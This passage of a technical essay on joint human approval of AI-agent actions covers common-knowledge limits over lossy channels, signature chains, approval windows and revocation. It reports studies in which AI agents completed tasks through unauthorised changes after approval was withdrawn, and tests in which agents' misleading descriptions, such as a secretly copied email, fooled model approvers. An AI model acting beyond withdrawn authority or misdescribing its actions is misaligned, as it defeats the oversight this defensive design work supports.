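The signers can get this knowledge over a lossy channel. Moses cites a result by Chandy and Misra that when messages can take any length of time, such knowledge requires a chain of messages passing through the parties in order, possibly by way of others. The chain needs no acknowledgements. If the engineer sends the file to the manager, the manager to the inspector and the inspector to the server, three messages must arrive, and the probability that all do so at the first attempt is 0.729. If each signature instead goes back to the server before the server contacts the next officer, five messages must arrive after the engineer has signed. The probability is then 0.59 at the first attempt,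 or 0.951 if each message can be resent once. As with threshold approval, a failure causes a delay.

### What a chain of signatures proves

A scheme can have the word "ordered" in its policy without enforcing any of this. In EP-QUORUM's plain ordered mode, the executor checks that the signatures fill the roster's slots in sequence and that the times written in them increase. This shows that somebody presented the signatures in the right order, but not that the officers signed in that order. Only the first two people on the roster can satisfy a 2-of-3 rule in this mode, so the inspector can't stand in for an absent engineer, as they could in threshold mode.

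Earlier versions offered a hash chain that was supposed to prove more. In version 03, which Schrock published on 19 July 2026, the manager's context could include a hash of the engineer's context, and the inspector's a hash of the manager's. But a context exists before anyone signs it, so somebody could prepare all three contexts in advance, compute the hashes, get the inspector to sign first and the engineer last, and then present the signatures in roster order. The signatures would all be valid and the hashes would match. The server couldn't distinguish that run from one in which the officers signed in the proper order, so the chain didn't prove the order of signing.

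Version 04 fixes this by hashing the whole of the previous approval, including the signature:

$$\text{link}_j = \text{SHA-256}(\text{label} \,\|\, \text{zero byte} \,\|\, \text{approval}_{j-1})$$

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, $\|$ joins data end to end, and the label is fixed text that identifies this use of the hash. The manager's context must contain the link computed from the engineer's approval. Nobody can compute that link before the engineer signs, because predicting the signature requires the engineer's key. If someone substitutes another valid signature by the engineer on the same context, the link changes and the manager must sign again.

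So if nobody can forge signatures or defeat the hash function, a server can verify from the new chain that the engineer's signature existed when the manager signed. It can't verify when either of them signed. It also can't verify that the manager saw the engineer's approval, and Moses's theorem is about what the signers know. The manager's device signs a context containing a string of characters, and nobody can tell from that string alone whether it corresponds to a valid signature. The server can check because it holds both approvals. If the manager is supposed to rely on the engineer's judgement, the design must also show the engineer's decision on the manager's screen, as Schrock recommends for high-value ordered policies.

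The new chain is off by default, even in ordered mode, so an organisation has to request it. The organisation can't convert old chains by relabelling them and must collect new signatures instead. Schrock does not claim to have a formal proof of the new construction. Three programs for verifying approvals, written in different programming languages, share one set of tests, but the same team wrote them all, so one misunderstanding could easily affect all three.

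### Launch keys and "at the same time"

Some two-person rules require people to act together. The best-known case is the pair of launch keys for a nuclear missile, which may seem to require simultaneous action.

Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes the launch procedure for the US Air Force's Minuteman III missiles. The two crew members must simultaneously turn a key and three "cooperative launch switches", which sends a "launch vote" to the missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* reports that the switches at a preserved Minuteman site in South Dakota are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* adds that they are spring-loaded, which presumably stops an officer from turning one and then walking over to the other.

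No human beings turn two keys at exactly the same instant, so the equipment has to allow some interval. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, calls it "a short interval of time", and neither he nor Wiese gives a figure in seconds. Call it $\delta$. If the officers turn their keys at times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the equipment sends the vote only if

$$|t_1 - t_2| \le \delta$$

If one officer turns a key and the other doesn't, no vote goes out and nothing is damaged. The specification therefore allows one officer to turn a key alone, so the key turns are not a simultaneous action in Moses's sense. The executor is the circuit that sends the vote. It has to detect that both turns fell within the interval, which it can do because both switches are wired to it. The officers count down aloud together to get their turns within the interval, but safety doesn't depend on what either knows about the other.

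The same structure applies between crews. Wiese explains that a launch takes votes from two separate crews, so a rogue crew can't launch by itself. According to the National Park Service, the second vote could also come from an airborne command post. The missile's equipment collects the votes, which can arrive one after the other. Several control centres together can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

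A designer who wants two officers to approve an AI action at nearly the same time can copy this by having one component measure the interval between their approvals on one clock. That measurement is stronger evidence than EP-QUORUM's window, which relies on times stated in the contexts. But if a server measures when signatures *arrive*, the interval includes network delays. On the grid's second channel, signatures that two officers make at the same instant may arrive two seconds apart. If $\delta$ is one second, the server will reject some genuine joint approvals, though it won't accept an approval that only one officer gave.

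### If the executor fails

A single executor creates two risks that need different remedies: a fault in it can stop every approved action, and a successful attack on it can bypass every approver.

If the server breaks down, the line stays in service. Running three copies, or replicas, of the server can prevent this. Signatures are easy to copy, and any replica that holds two valid ones can verify that the officers approved. This may be enough for opening breakers, since repeating the command has no effect once a breaker is open. But two replicas could each receive a valid approval for the same payment and each make it, because the signatures don't show whether another replica has already paid. The replicas therefore have to agree on which of them may use the approval.

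They can do this by majority vote. Before acting, a replica needs promises from two of the three, counting itself, and each replica gives only one promise per approval. Any two majorities of three have a member in common, so two replicas can't both succeed. If replica A asks B and C over the lossy channel, each exchange of request and reply succeeds with probability 0.81. A needs only one of them, so if neither has promised its vote elsewhere, A succeeds at the first attempt with probability

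$$1 - (0.19)^2 = 0.9639$$

These steps don't have to happen at the same time. B can promise at noon, and A can make the payment before C hears about the promise a minute later, if C hears about it at all.

Computer scientists call this problem *consensus*. Ordinary consensus requires the parties to decide on the same value, but they may decide at different times, so replicas don't need common knowledge to reach it. Halpern and Moses give "reaching agreement" as an example of a simultaneous action, and agreement that everyone must reach at the same moment, such as the form van der Meyden studied, does require common knowledge. Moses describes an efficient protocol for ordinary consensus that he designed with Castañeda and Gonczarowski. Roughly, a party decides on 0 when it knows that somebody started with 0, and on 1 when it knows that nobody knows of a 0. The second rule requires a party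 to know about other parties' knowledge, but only to a finite depth.

Lost messages can still stop replicas from deciding. Under the voting rule above, replicas can also get stuck if each promises its vote to itself, so practical protocols need a safe way to start another round. In both cases, no payment goes out. It is harder to handle a crash after A wins the vote, because B and C can't tell whether A had already paid. If they do nothing, the payment may never happen, and if they try again, it may happen twice. Voting doesn't settle this, so the designer has to choose whether to retry based on which error is worse, or make the action safe to repeat.

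Replication does little against an attacker. If any one of three replicas can open the breakers, the attacker has three possible targets instead of one. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype for AI agents in which seven evaluators of five kinds, including policy checks, a simulation and a route to a human, examine the same file. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator. A component called the broker then issues a temporary credential limited to that change, typically lasting five minutes for destructive actions. The control services, including the broker, each run as three replicas in separate data-centre zones. The design protects against one evaluator's mistake and against an outage, but He and Yu assume that no attacker has taken over the services that check approvals and issue credentials. A corrupted broker could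 presumably issue a credential for a change that no evaluator had approved.

EP-QUORUM reduces how much of the system must be trusted by separating the collection of signatures from the decision to act. A corrupted collector can withhold signatures or try to mislead an officer about what they are signing, but it can't forge an officer's signature. Because a corrupted executor can skip the approval check entirely, it makes sense to keep the executor small and as close as possible to the physical action, as Minuteman does by requiring the missile itself to receive two votes.

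In the grid, the best place for the gate is the device that drives both breakers. If each breaker checked the signatures itself, no single corrupted device could open both. But each breaker would then act on whichever messages had reached it, and the design would be version two.

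## Withdrawn, expired and mismatched approvals

Even if nobody has tampered with the control server or its gate, the server can open the breakers without the officers' consent. An officer may have changed her mind since signing, the approval may be older than it looks, or the officers' screens may have shown something other than what they signed.

A lost signature only delays the action. Losing a withdrawal is worse, because that message was supposed to stop it.

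### Why the server can't know that nobody has withdrawn

Suppose the server may open the breakers only if, at that moment, two officers have signed and neither has withdrawn. By the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, the server must then know that neither has withdrawn. Call the officers Ada and Ben, and compare two runs:

- **Run 1:** Both sign at 11:50, both signatures arrive, nobody withdraws, and the server opens the breakers at noon.
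- **Run 2:** The same things happen, except that Ada sends a withdrawal at 11:59 and the channel loses it.

The server has the same local history at noon in both runs, so it opens the breakers in both and breaks the rule in run 2. The same argument applies to any other moment when it might act. Only a server that never opens the breakers follows this rule in every run.

The grid's second channel, which loses no messages but may take 2 seconds to deliver one, has the same problem if Ada withdraws one second before noon. Asking her first doesn't help either. A reply of "I still approve" shows that she hadn't withdrawn when she sent it, but she can withdraw before it arrives.

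Signatures are easier because "Ada has signed" is what Moses calls a *stable* fact: once true, it stays true. But "Ada has not withdrawn" can become false at any time, so evidence for it goes out of date. A designer therefore has to replace the rule with one the server can follow.

### Counting a withdrawal from receipt

Under one replacement, the server may not open the breakers once it has *received* a withdrawal, which it can always check. It must check and open them in one indivisible step, since a withdrawal could otherwise arrive between the two.

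Ada is now the one who can't be sure that her message arrived. On the channel that loses 10 percent of messages, one withdrawal arrives with probability 0.9, and at least one of three copies arrives with probability 0.999. She should keep resending until the server confirms that it has recorded her withdrawal and hasn't acted. But if the channel loses every copy sent before noon, the breakers open, so the scheme is not fail-closed for withdrawals.

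The effect of a withdrawal also depends on which component receives it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels an agent's task, gets a successful response, revokes the agent's credential and sees its process exit. But a remote queue has already accepted a message from the task, so another machine can still carry out the action. In the paper's protocol, each service that can perform an action installs a barrier and then refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authority. Each service must also account for what it accepted earlier. In a small set of tests without real outside services, cancelling the task or revoking its authority centrally still let a late action through, but adding the barrier stopped it. If a service can't confirm its barrier, the protocol reports "indeterminate" rather than success.

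A withdrawal that arrives in time for one action may be too late for another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revocation can't take back information from someone who has already received it. Officers can close a breaker again, but that doesn't undo a blackout.

An AI agent could in principle check for withdrawals itself. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with five models on 18 office and software tasks. The models' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task through an unauthorised change when the service itself did not check authorisation.

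| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column is partly unfair, since in many of those runs the models had no way to discover the change. But their tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and Sonnet still completed 9 of those runs without authority. The status column is more worrying for a designer, because most of the models rarely used the tool. The approval check belongs in the executor, because when the service checked the approval at the moment of acting, it blocked every unauthorised change,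 whatever the agent believed.

### Promising not to withdraw until a stated time

The other replacement limits Ada instead. Her approval states an expiry time, and she gives up the right to withdraw before then. The server can therefore rely on her approval until that time without hearing from her again. Computer scientists call this kind of time-limited promise a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea to keep copies of files consistent across machines. With leases, ordinary failures such as lost messages make a system slower but not incorrect.

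Leases depend on clocks. Suppose an approval lasts $\tau$ seconds and every clock is within $\varepsilon$ seconds of true time. A fast clock on Ada's device can make the expiry time $\varepsilon$ seconds too late, and a slow clock on the server can delay expiry by another $\varepsilon$ seconds. The last possible use is therefore at most $\tau + 2\varepsilon$ seconds after issue, a bound Santos-Grueiro proved for a similar design.

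Suppose $\tau = 300$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, Ada's clock is one second fast, and the server's is one second slow. Ada wants to let a repair crew into the yard once her approval has expired.

| True time | Ada's clock | Server's clock | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 12:00:01 | 11:59:59 | Ada signs an approval that expires at 12:05:01 |
| 12:05:00 | 12:05:01 | 12:04:59 | Ada's clock reaches the expiry time, and she lets the crew in |
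| 12:05:01 | 12:05:02 | 12:05:00 | The server has a second left on its clock and opens the breakers |
| 12:05:02 | 12:05:03 | 12:05:01 | The approval expires on the server's clock |

The server could have acted up to $\tau + 2\varepsilon = 302$ seconds after Ada signed. To prevent this, it should stop $2\varepsilon$ before the written expiry, at 12:04:59 on its own clock. If the clock errors run the other way, this margin leaves only 296 usable seconds. The guarantee fails if a clock drifts by more than $\varepsilon$, so an auditor should ask who monitors the clocks.

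Some schemes contain an unstated promise like this. In Snowflake's list of request states, an approved request can only run or expire. An approver who has a change of mind after approving may have to wait up to three days for the request to expire.

The two replacements work well together. Ada's promise lets the server act without checking with her, and the server can still stop if a withdrawal reaches it in time, though Ada can't count on that.

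A third option is to use short approvals that Ada's console renews automatically until she stops it. Suppose the console sends a renewal every 10 seconds and each lasts 35 seconds. The approval lapses if three renewals in a row fail to arrive, which has probability 0.001 for any given three. Withdrawal is fail-closed, because once Ada stops the renewals, her approval ends within 35 seconds plus clock error, even if the channel loses everything she sends afterwards. However, an automatic renewal shows only that Ada hasn't pressed stop, which is weaker than a fresh decision to approve.

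### What an approval window limits

Suppose Ada approves an outage on Monday and the operators then abandon the request. An attacker who corrupts Ben on Thursday could add his signature to hers and get the breakers opened. EP-QUORUM's window is meant to prevent this. Schrock describes it as a limit on how long a partly approved request can be completed, which makes the remaining approvers less useful to an attacker.

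EP-QUORUM's 900-second window doesn't limit how long the executor may wait once it has enough signatures. A separate validity period does, and in Schrock's examples it ends 15 minutes after each approver's context is issued. Snowflake's three-day limit for repeating an approved command also restricts the wait after approval, so comparing it with the 900-second window is misleading. It is fairer to compare how old an approval can be when the action happens. With Schrock's example values, the maximum is 15 minutes. With Snowflake's two default limits of three days each, an operation can run almost six days after the first approver voted. If an administrator chooses the longest request period, 14 days, the two limits total 17 days.

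The longer limits suit administrators who may be away for a weekend. But Snowflake checks only that the requester repeats exactly the same command, and the command's effect may have changed in six days. A power line outage can likewise be safe on Monday but cause a blackout on Thursday if another line has failed by then.

Short windows have drawbacks too, because an approval can expire before enough officers sign. Suppose all three officers receive a request together and each takes an exponentially distributed time to sign, averaging ten minutes. Once one has signed, the chance that neither of the others signs within $w$ minutes is $e^{-2w/10}$, which is about 5 percent for a 15-minute window and 37 percent for a 5-minute window. If there are only two officers and both must sign, a 15-minute window fails 22 percent of the time.

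Each failure requires asking people for approval again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests tire approvers and lead them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, while too few leave old permissions in force. It also notes that a permission can become inappropriate before it expires, for example because the task is finished. A designer can add conditions that end an approval early, such as any change in the state of a neighbouring line.

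### Why written times and offline checks aren't enough

If the attacker in the Monday example has Ben's key, he can sign on Thursday and write Monday's date in the signed context. The data is then identical to what Ben would have produced by signing on Monday, so examining the signature cannot reveal the difference.

The executor can get better evidence by generating a random number for each request and requiring every approver to sign it. If it issues the number at 11:50 and receives Ben's signature at 11:52, somebody used Ben's key between those times, whatever time the signature states, because nobody could have guessed the number before 11:50. Schrock requires the number to have at least 128 random bits and forbids the service that collects the signatures from choosing it. The shared number also stops that service from combining Ada's signature from an abandoned attempt with Ben's from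 a later one.

An auditor who sees the signatures a year later did not watch them arrive, so if it matters whether Ben signed before or after a thief took his key, the auditor needs an independent record, such as an outside timestamp. If there is no such record, Schrock requires the verifier to report that the order can't be determined.

A related limit is that checking signatures offline, using only stored data, can't detect a later revocation. Suppose the company revokes Ben's key at 11:55 because he has lost his phone. The stored signatures and the list of keys saved with them don't change, so the signatures still pass at noon. Schrock writes that offline verification establishes "authenticity, not currency". That is enough for an auditor checking whether an approval was valid when the executor acted. An executor about to act also has to check the current key directory, and it shouldn't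 act if it gets no response.

The directory's answer, like Ada's "I still approve", can also be out of date by the time it arrives. The organisation can again either treat a revocation as taking effect when notice of it reaches the executor, or have the directory guarantee that a key will stay valid for a stated time.

### Signing one action and seeing another

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to the exchange Bybit. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to North Korea. Moving funds from the wallet required signatures from several people, and the thieves had tampered with the web interface that showed the signers each transaction. The authorized signers saw a routine transfer, but their valid signatures approved a transaction that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

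A joint approval can mean two different things here:

$$\forall i\,\exists a:\ i \text{ approved } a \qquad \text{or} \qquad \exists a\,\forall i:\ i \text{ approved } a$$

Joint approval requires that all the approvers approved the same action and that the executor performs that action. It isn't enough for each approver to have approved some action, because they may have approved different ones.

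Each signed context includes a hash of the action, or *digest*. Matching digests mean that the approvers signed the same data. The executor should also carry out the stored action that they signed, rather than a new copy from the agent.

The digest has to cover everything that affects the result. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, for flaws since fixed, in which AI agent products did something that an approval didn't cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval. One product, for example, displayed a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one, a user approved a command to run a script, and the product ran the script even after someone had rewritten it. A digest of the command would not have helped, because the command was the same. The digest must also cover the script's contents, or the executor must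 check that they haven't changed.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports that European payment rules require something similar. The code that authorises a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code.

Binding alone wouldn't have protected Bybit, because every signer could have signed the same digest while looking at a false description of it. Schrock considers this the most serious risk in his protocol. The device that holds an approver's key typically signs a digest without displaying what it represents, so the approver relies on the description on the screen. A dishonest collecting service could even show each officer a different description.

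The remedy is a *trusted display*, where software outside the agent's control produces the description from the same data the digest covers. For the most serious actions, Schrock also requires the important details to appear on a second display that the collecting service doesn't control. Even then, a compromised phone could show the wrong information.

### Fifteen language models as approvers

Some AI products now send approval requests to another language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested how much a trusted display helps such approvers, using 15 current models from nine vendors. They wrote 23 attacks and 11 "near misses", harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious. Each model judged every request in three forms: the agent's own description, a card generated from the actual action with the agent's explanation attached, and the card alone. Each model judged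 each form four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

| | Agent's description | Card with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models together | 30% | 98% |
| Range across models | 13–52% | 90–100% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

In one attack, the agent sent an email that the user had asked for but secretly copied it to another address. All 15 models approved the agent's description but refused the card, which listed both recipients.

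The 16 percent refusal rate for harmless cards is probably too pessimistic. Only the card showed the contents of messages and files, and the researchers had filled these in with dummy text such as "report placeholder". The models gave this text as a reason for 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless cards, and without those 88 the rate would be about 2 percent. The dummy text explains little of the improvement against attacks. The models would still have caught 92 percent of attacks if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss.

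The gap between 30 and 98 percent is partly due to how the researchers built the test, since some descriptions contained no sign of the attack, though a lying agent could realistically write such descriptions. A bigger limitation is that the study involved no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often people would catch these attacks. It also used only a few handmade requests.

The models judged alone, but the results matter for joint approval. If two approvers each caught 30 percent of attacks independently, both would miss $0.7^2 = 49$ percent. But in three of the eight families of attack, the models working from the agent's description caught nothing, and more approvers reading the same description would have caught nothing either. Raising $k$ gives the executor more evidence about who approved, but whether it knows what they approved depends on what each of them saw.

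## Joint action over channels that lose messages

Suppose the officers have all signed the right request and none has withdrawn. In version two of the grid, the two stations still have to open their breakers at the same moment, and each can act only on the messages that have reached it. By Proposition 4, they need common knowledge to do this. They can't get it over a lossy channel, so stations that obey the specification in every run never open their breakers.

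### Two conditions on the channel

Halpern and Moses don't try to define lossy communication completely. They state two conditions that any reasonable definition would have to satisfy, and say that communication is *not guaranteed* in a system that meets both:

- NG1: at any moment in any run, it is possible that nobody will receive another message.
- NG2: if a party has received nothing since some earlier moment, then for all it knows, nobody else has received anything since that moment either.

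Message failure is "possible" at a given moment if the messages fail in some run of the system that has the same history up to that moment, the same starting information and the same clock readings.

The grid's first channel meets both conditions because it can lose any message regardless of what happens to the others. It loses twelve messages in a row only once in a trillion attempts, but the conditions still hold because a run in which this happens is possible, however unlikely.

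Some systems don't satisfy NG2. If a bell rang at both stations whenever the channel lost a message, and the bell never failed, a station that heard no bell would know that its message had arrived.

### Messages can't create common knowledge

Theorem 5 of Halpern and Moses applies to any group of two or more parties in a system that meets these conditions. Take any run $r$ and any time $t$. Let $r^-$ be a run with the same starting information and clock readings in which nobody receives a message before $t$. Then for every fact $\varphi$,

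$$C\varphi \text{ holds at } (r,t) \iff C\varphi \text{ holds at } (r^-,t)$$

So whatever is common knowledge after an exchange of messages would also have been common knowledge if none of them had arrived.

The proof relies on a property of links. If one member of the group has the same local history at two points, then $\varphi$ is common knowledge at both points or at neither. The rest is an induction on the number of messages that the parties receive in $r$ before $t$. For the two stations, it goes as follows:

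1. If they receive no messages, each has the same local history in $r$ as in $r^-$, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose the claim holds for every run with at most $k$ received messages, and that $r$ has $k+1$. Say the east station receives the last one, at time $t'$. The west station then receives nothing between $t'$ and $t$.
3. By NG2, there is a run $r'$ that matches $r$ up to $t'$ and looks the same to the west station until $t$, but in which the east station's last message never arrives. At most $k$ messages arrive in $r'$ before $t$, so the claim holds for $r'$.
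4. The west station has the same local history at $(r,t)$ and $(r',t)$. So $\varphi$ is common knowledge at $(r,t)$ exactly when it is at $(r',t)$, and therefore exactly when it is at $(r^-,t)$.

With more parties, any group member except the one who received the last message can take the west station's role in the proof. The proof doesn't depend on what the messages contain or who sends them, so relays, duplicates and cleverly worded acknowledgements don't help.

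The theorem does not rule out common knowledge from other sources. If the stations share a clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any messages arrive.

Corollary 6 also assumes that parties who receive no messages don't act. The generals satisfy this assumption because they have no plan in advance, and the stations satisfy it because they are fail-closed. Let $\psi$ be "both breakers are opening". In a run without messages, $\psi$ is never true, so it is never common knowledge. By Theorem 5, $\psi$ isn't common knowledge in any other run either. But under a correct protocol, $\psi$ must be common knowledge whenever the breakers open, so they never open.

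An auditor can use this result to check a vendor's description of a system. Suppose the vendor says that the actuators act only together, communicate over a lossy channel, and do nothing without approval. If the system has ever performed an action, then either some actuators can act without the others, or another part of the description is wrong.

### Three acknowledgements between the stations

The west station collects two signatures and sends the message "Approved, open at noon". The stations then exchange three acknowledgements, and every message arrives.

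| Latest message to arrive | Who is uncertain | What that station can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| West's proposal | West | East never heard of the plan and will stay shut |
| First acknowledgement, from East | East | West is still waiting for this acknowledgement and will stay shut |
| Second acknowledgement, from West | West | East is still waiting for this acknowledgement and will stay shut |
| Third acknowledgement, from East | East | West is still waiting for this acknowledgement and will stay shut |

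Suppose the designer decides that three acknowledgements are enough. The east station then opens its breaker without knowing whether the third acknowledgement arrived. To be safe, the west station has to open its breaker even if that acknowledgement didn't arrive. Then the third acknowledgement has no effect on what either station does, and the designer can delete it. The same argument removes the second acknowledgement, then the first, then the proposal, leaving a protocol with no messages, in which the stations open their breakers without approval or not at all. Halpern and Moses give this argument, and *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) uses it too.

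### How much loss does it take?

In *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem*, Godard and Perdereau (2021) worked out which patterns of message loss prevent agreement. In their version, two generals each send one messenger a day and must reach the same yes-or-no decision. If both start with the same preference, the decision must match it.

| Messengers the enemy might capture | Can the generals agree? |
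|---|---|
| None | Yes, in one day |
| Only one general's, and both know whose | Yes, in one day |
| Only one general's, but they don't know whose | Yes, in two days |
| At most one a day, from either side | No |
| Any | No |

The fourth row is surprising, because at least one messenger gets through every day. The grid shows why this isn't enough. Suppose the west station has the signatures, each station sends the other one message, and the channel loses at most one of the two. There are three possibilities:

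- Only West's message is lost. East has heard nothing of the approval and stays shut, so West must stay shut too.
- Both messages arrive. West has received the same message as in the previous case, so it stays shut, and East must as well.
- Only East's message is lost. East has received the same message as when both arrived, so it stays shut, and so must West.

Over $r$ rounds there are $3^r$ possible patterns. Godard and Perdereau show how to arrange them all in a line so that any two neighbours look the same to one of the parties. Twelve rounds give 531,441 patterns, and the stations stay shut in all of them.

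The second row is more useful to a designer. Suppose the line from east to west never loses a message, but the line from west to east might. West sends "open at noon", East replies whether it received the message, and both open only if East did. This works if the stations share an exact clock and the reply always arrives before noon. If the east-to-west line loses even one message in a million, the guarantee no longer holds, although the line may be good enough in practice.

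Borrill (2026), in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that the impossibility comes from modelling communication as one-way messages, which he argues nature doesn't require. He proposes building systems from two-sided transactions that either complete for both ends or leave both unchanged. A completed transaction would then be common knowledge.

Borrill is right that the theorem depends on its model, and it wouldn't apply to a system built from transactions that never complete at one end alone. But a link that guarantees this already provides what the generals were trying to construct, and it is unclear whether hardware can provide it. If someone cuts the cable just as a transaction is finishing, each end has to decide whether the transaction completed, based only on what has reached that end. An auditor should ask the vendor of such a link what happens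 in that case.

### Looser timing doesn't help

Perhaps the requirement to act at the same moment is too strict. An AI agent might arrange a sale in which a bank releases the money on one system and a land registry transfers the title on another. It may not matter if one happens a week before the other, as long as both happen or neither does.

Halpern and Moses show that even eventual joint action is impossible when communication is not guaranteed. Such action requires eventual common knowledge, written $C^{\diamond}\varphi$, in which every party eventually comes to know both $\varphi$ and that $C^{\diamond}\varphi$ holds, with no time limit. By Theorem 9, if $C^{\diamond}\varphi$ never holds in a run where nobody receives a message, it never holds in any run with the same starting information and clock readings. The same is true of epsilon-common knowledge, in which the parties must gain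 the corresponding knowledge within epsilon time units of one another.

To prove the claim for $C^{\diamond}\varphi$, suppose that $C^{\diamond}\varphi$ holds in some such runs. In each of them, every party eventually knows $C^{\diamond}\varphi$. Among these runs, pick one with the fewest messages received before the last party comes to know it.

If the count is zero, each party has the same history as in the run without messages, so it would know $C^{\diamond}\varphi$ there too, which is impossible because $C^{\diamond}\varphi$ is false there. If the count isn't zero, let the bank be the party that receives the last counted message. By NG1 and NG2, there is a second run that looks the same to the registry throughout this period, but in which the bank does not receive that message and nobody receives anything afterwards. The registry still comes to know $C^{\diamond}\varphi$, so $C^{\diamond}\varphi$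 holds in the second run. But fewer messages arrive in that run, which contradicts the choice of the first.

Proposition 10 applies this to action. Suppose a protocol guarantees that if either party acts, the other eventually will. Any party that acts therefore knows that somebody has acted, and that both parties will know this at some time. This makes "somebody has acted" eventual common knowledge. But nobody acts in a run without messages, so by Theorem 9 the fact that somebody has acted never becomes eventual common knowledge in any run. Therefore, neither party ever acts.

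This result assumes that the channel may fail permanently. Fagin and colleagues point out that the looser guarantee is achievable if every message eventually arrives, however late. The bank can release the money and notify the registry, which transfers the title when the notice arrives. An engineer who resends the notice until the registry replies assumes that the channel will eventually work again, which is often reasonable if somebody is responsible for repairing it.

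Gonczarowski and Moses propose a newer definition of common knowledge that also relaxes the timing requirement but still requires guaranteed delivery. Under their definition, a note that a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver is common knowledge between the sender when she sends it and the recipient when it arrives, provided that pigeons always arrive. If a hawk might catch the pigeon, the note could be sent but never arrive, so it is no longer common knowledge in their sense.

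### What happens if nobody hears anything

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* mentions one exception to the impossibility, an outcome fixed in advance. Suppose the two stations also operate a power link, with one feeding in power and the other taking it out, and that running either end alone causes damage. Engineers set both ends to stop at 14:00. If the stations share an exact clock, they stop together without exchanging messages.

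Now suppose the engineers let two officers extend the run to 15:00 by signing an approval. A station that receives no message still stops at 14:00. But continuing past 14:00 is now a simultaneous action that depends on messages, so by Corollary 6, stations that follow a correct protocol stop at 14:00 even when every message about the extension arrives.

If the stations instead run until somebody tells them to stop, and must stop at the same moment, a correct protocol over a lossy channel never lets them stop. The same problem arises if copies of an AI agent control the two stations and the officers want to shut both down at once. For most AI systems, it would be better to let each copy stop as soon as it receives the order, because one copy stopping early usually does less harm than both continuing.

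There is a better option if the link can tolerate a short gap between the two stops. Halpern and Moses describe two parties with synchronised clocks who send each other "OK" at regular intervals, but only while every earlier "OK" has arrived. When the channel loses one, the party that was expecting it stops sending, and the other notices one interval later. Suppose the stations do this every second, and each stops its end of the link when an "OK" fails to arrive. They then always stop within about a second of each other, because once one station stops sending, the other receives no "OK", whatever messages the channel loses. The officers therefore need to reach only one station to stop both ends.

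This is consistent with Theorem 9, because the stations stop when no messages arrive. However, ordinary losses also stop the link. On the channel that loses 10 percent of messages, both stations' messages arrive with probability 0.81, so the link runs for only about five seconds on average. If each station sends three copies every second, the probability rises to 0.998 and the average to about eight minutes. No such arrangement can *start* both ends within a second of each other, because starting depends on messages getting through.

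### Fail-closed stations and deadlines

The gate in EP-QUORUM is fail-closed, but a pair of these gates is not necessarily fail-closed. Suppose each station runs its own copy, and the officers' approvals expire at noon. Both signatures reach the west station at 11:59:58, and it opens its breaker. One signature doesn't reach the east station until 12:00:01, so that station rejects the expired approval. Each gate worked correctly, but the equipment is damaged because only one breaker opened.

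Schrock designed the gate for a single executor. *EP Architecture* (2026), an Internet-Draft on evidence for approvals, states that it does not define a "distributed consensus system". A designer with several actuators therefore has to add coordination separately.

Engineers usually deal with lost messages by resending them. Without a deadline, this eventually gets a message through on any channel that doesn't fail permanently. With a noon deadline, there is time for only a limited number of copies, and the channel can lose all of them. On the grid's first channel, sending ten copies reduces the risk of losing them all to one in ten billion, which may well be acceptable, but NG2 and Theorem 5 still hold.

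A deadline can cause the same problem on a channel that never loses messages. If there is no upper limit on how long a message can take, an approval for an action at noon might arrive after noon, which has the same effect on that action as losing the message. Halpern and Moses prove that the conclusion of Theorem 5 also holds for channels like this (Theorem 7), and that such channels do not help parties act within any fixed time of one another (Theorem 11).

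In *Two Farmers and Common Knowledge*, Brooker tells a story about two farmers who will lose their land unless they harvest a shared vineyard on the same morning. Their messengers keep stopping at a karaoke bar, where they can sing more or less forever. One farmer gets elected and passes a law limiting how long anyone may sing. This solves the problem because every message now arrives within a known time, and the farmers have a whole morning to spare.

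An auditor should compare each approval window with the channel's longest possible delay. If the delay has no limit, or could exceed the time left in the window, the auditor has to treat the channel as lossy, even if the network supplier guarantees delivery.

### Changing the design

The most dependable remedy is to move the decision to a single executor that controls both breakers directly, as in version one of the grid. Its connections to the breakers must be reliable enough that engineers can treat a failure as a broken machine rather than a lost message.

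Another remedy is to make acting alone harmless. If the engineers replace the vulnerable equipment so that one open breaker does no damage, each station can check the signatures and act independently. Under Proposition 10, the designer must be able either to reverse the first action or to accept one open breaker permanently, not just until the other station catches up, because it may never do so. In the property sale, for example, the bank could hold the money where it can still return it to the buyer.

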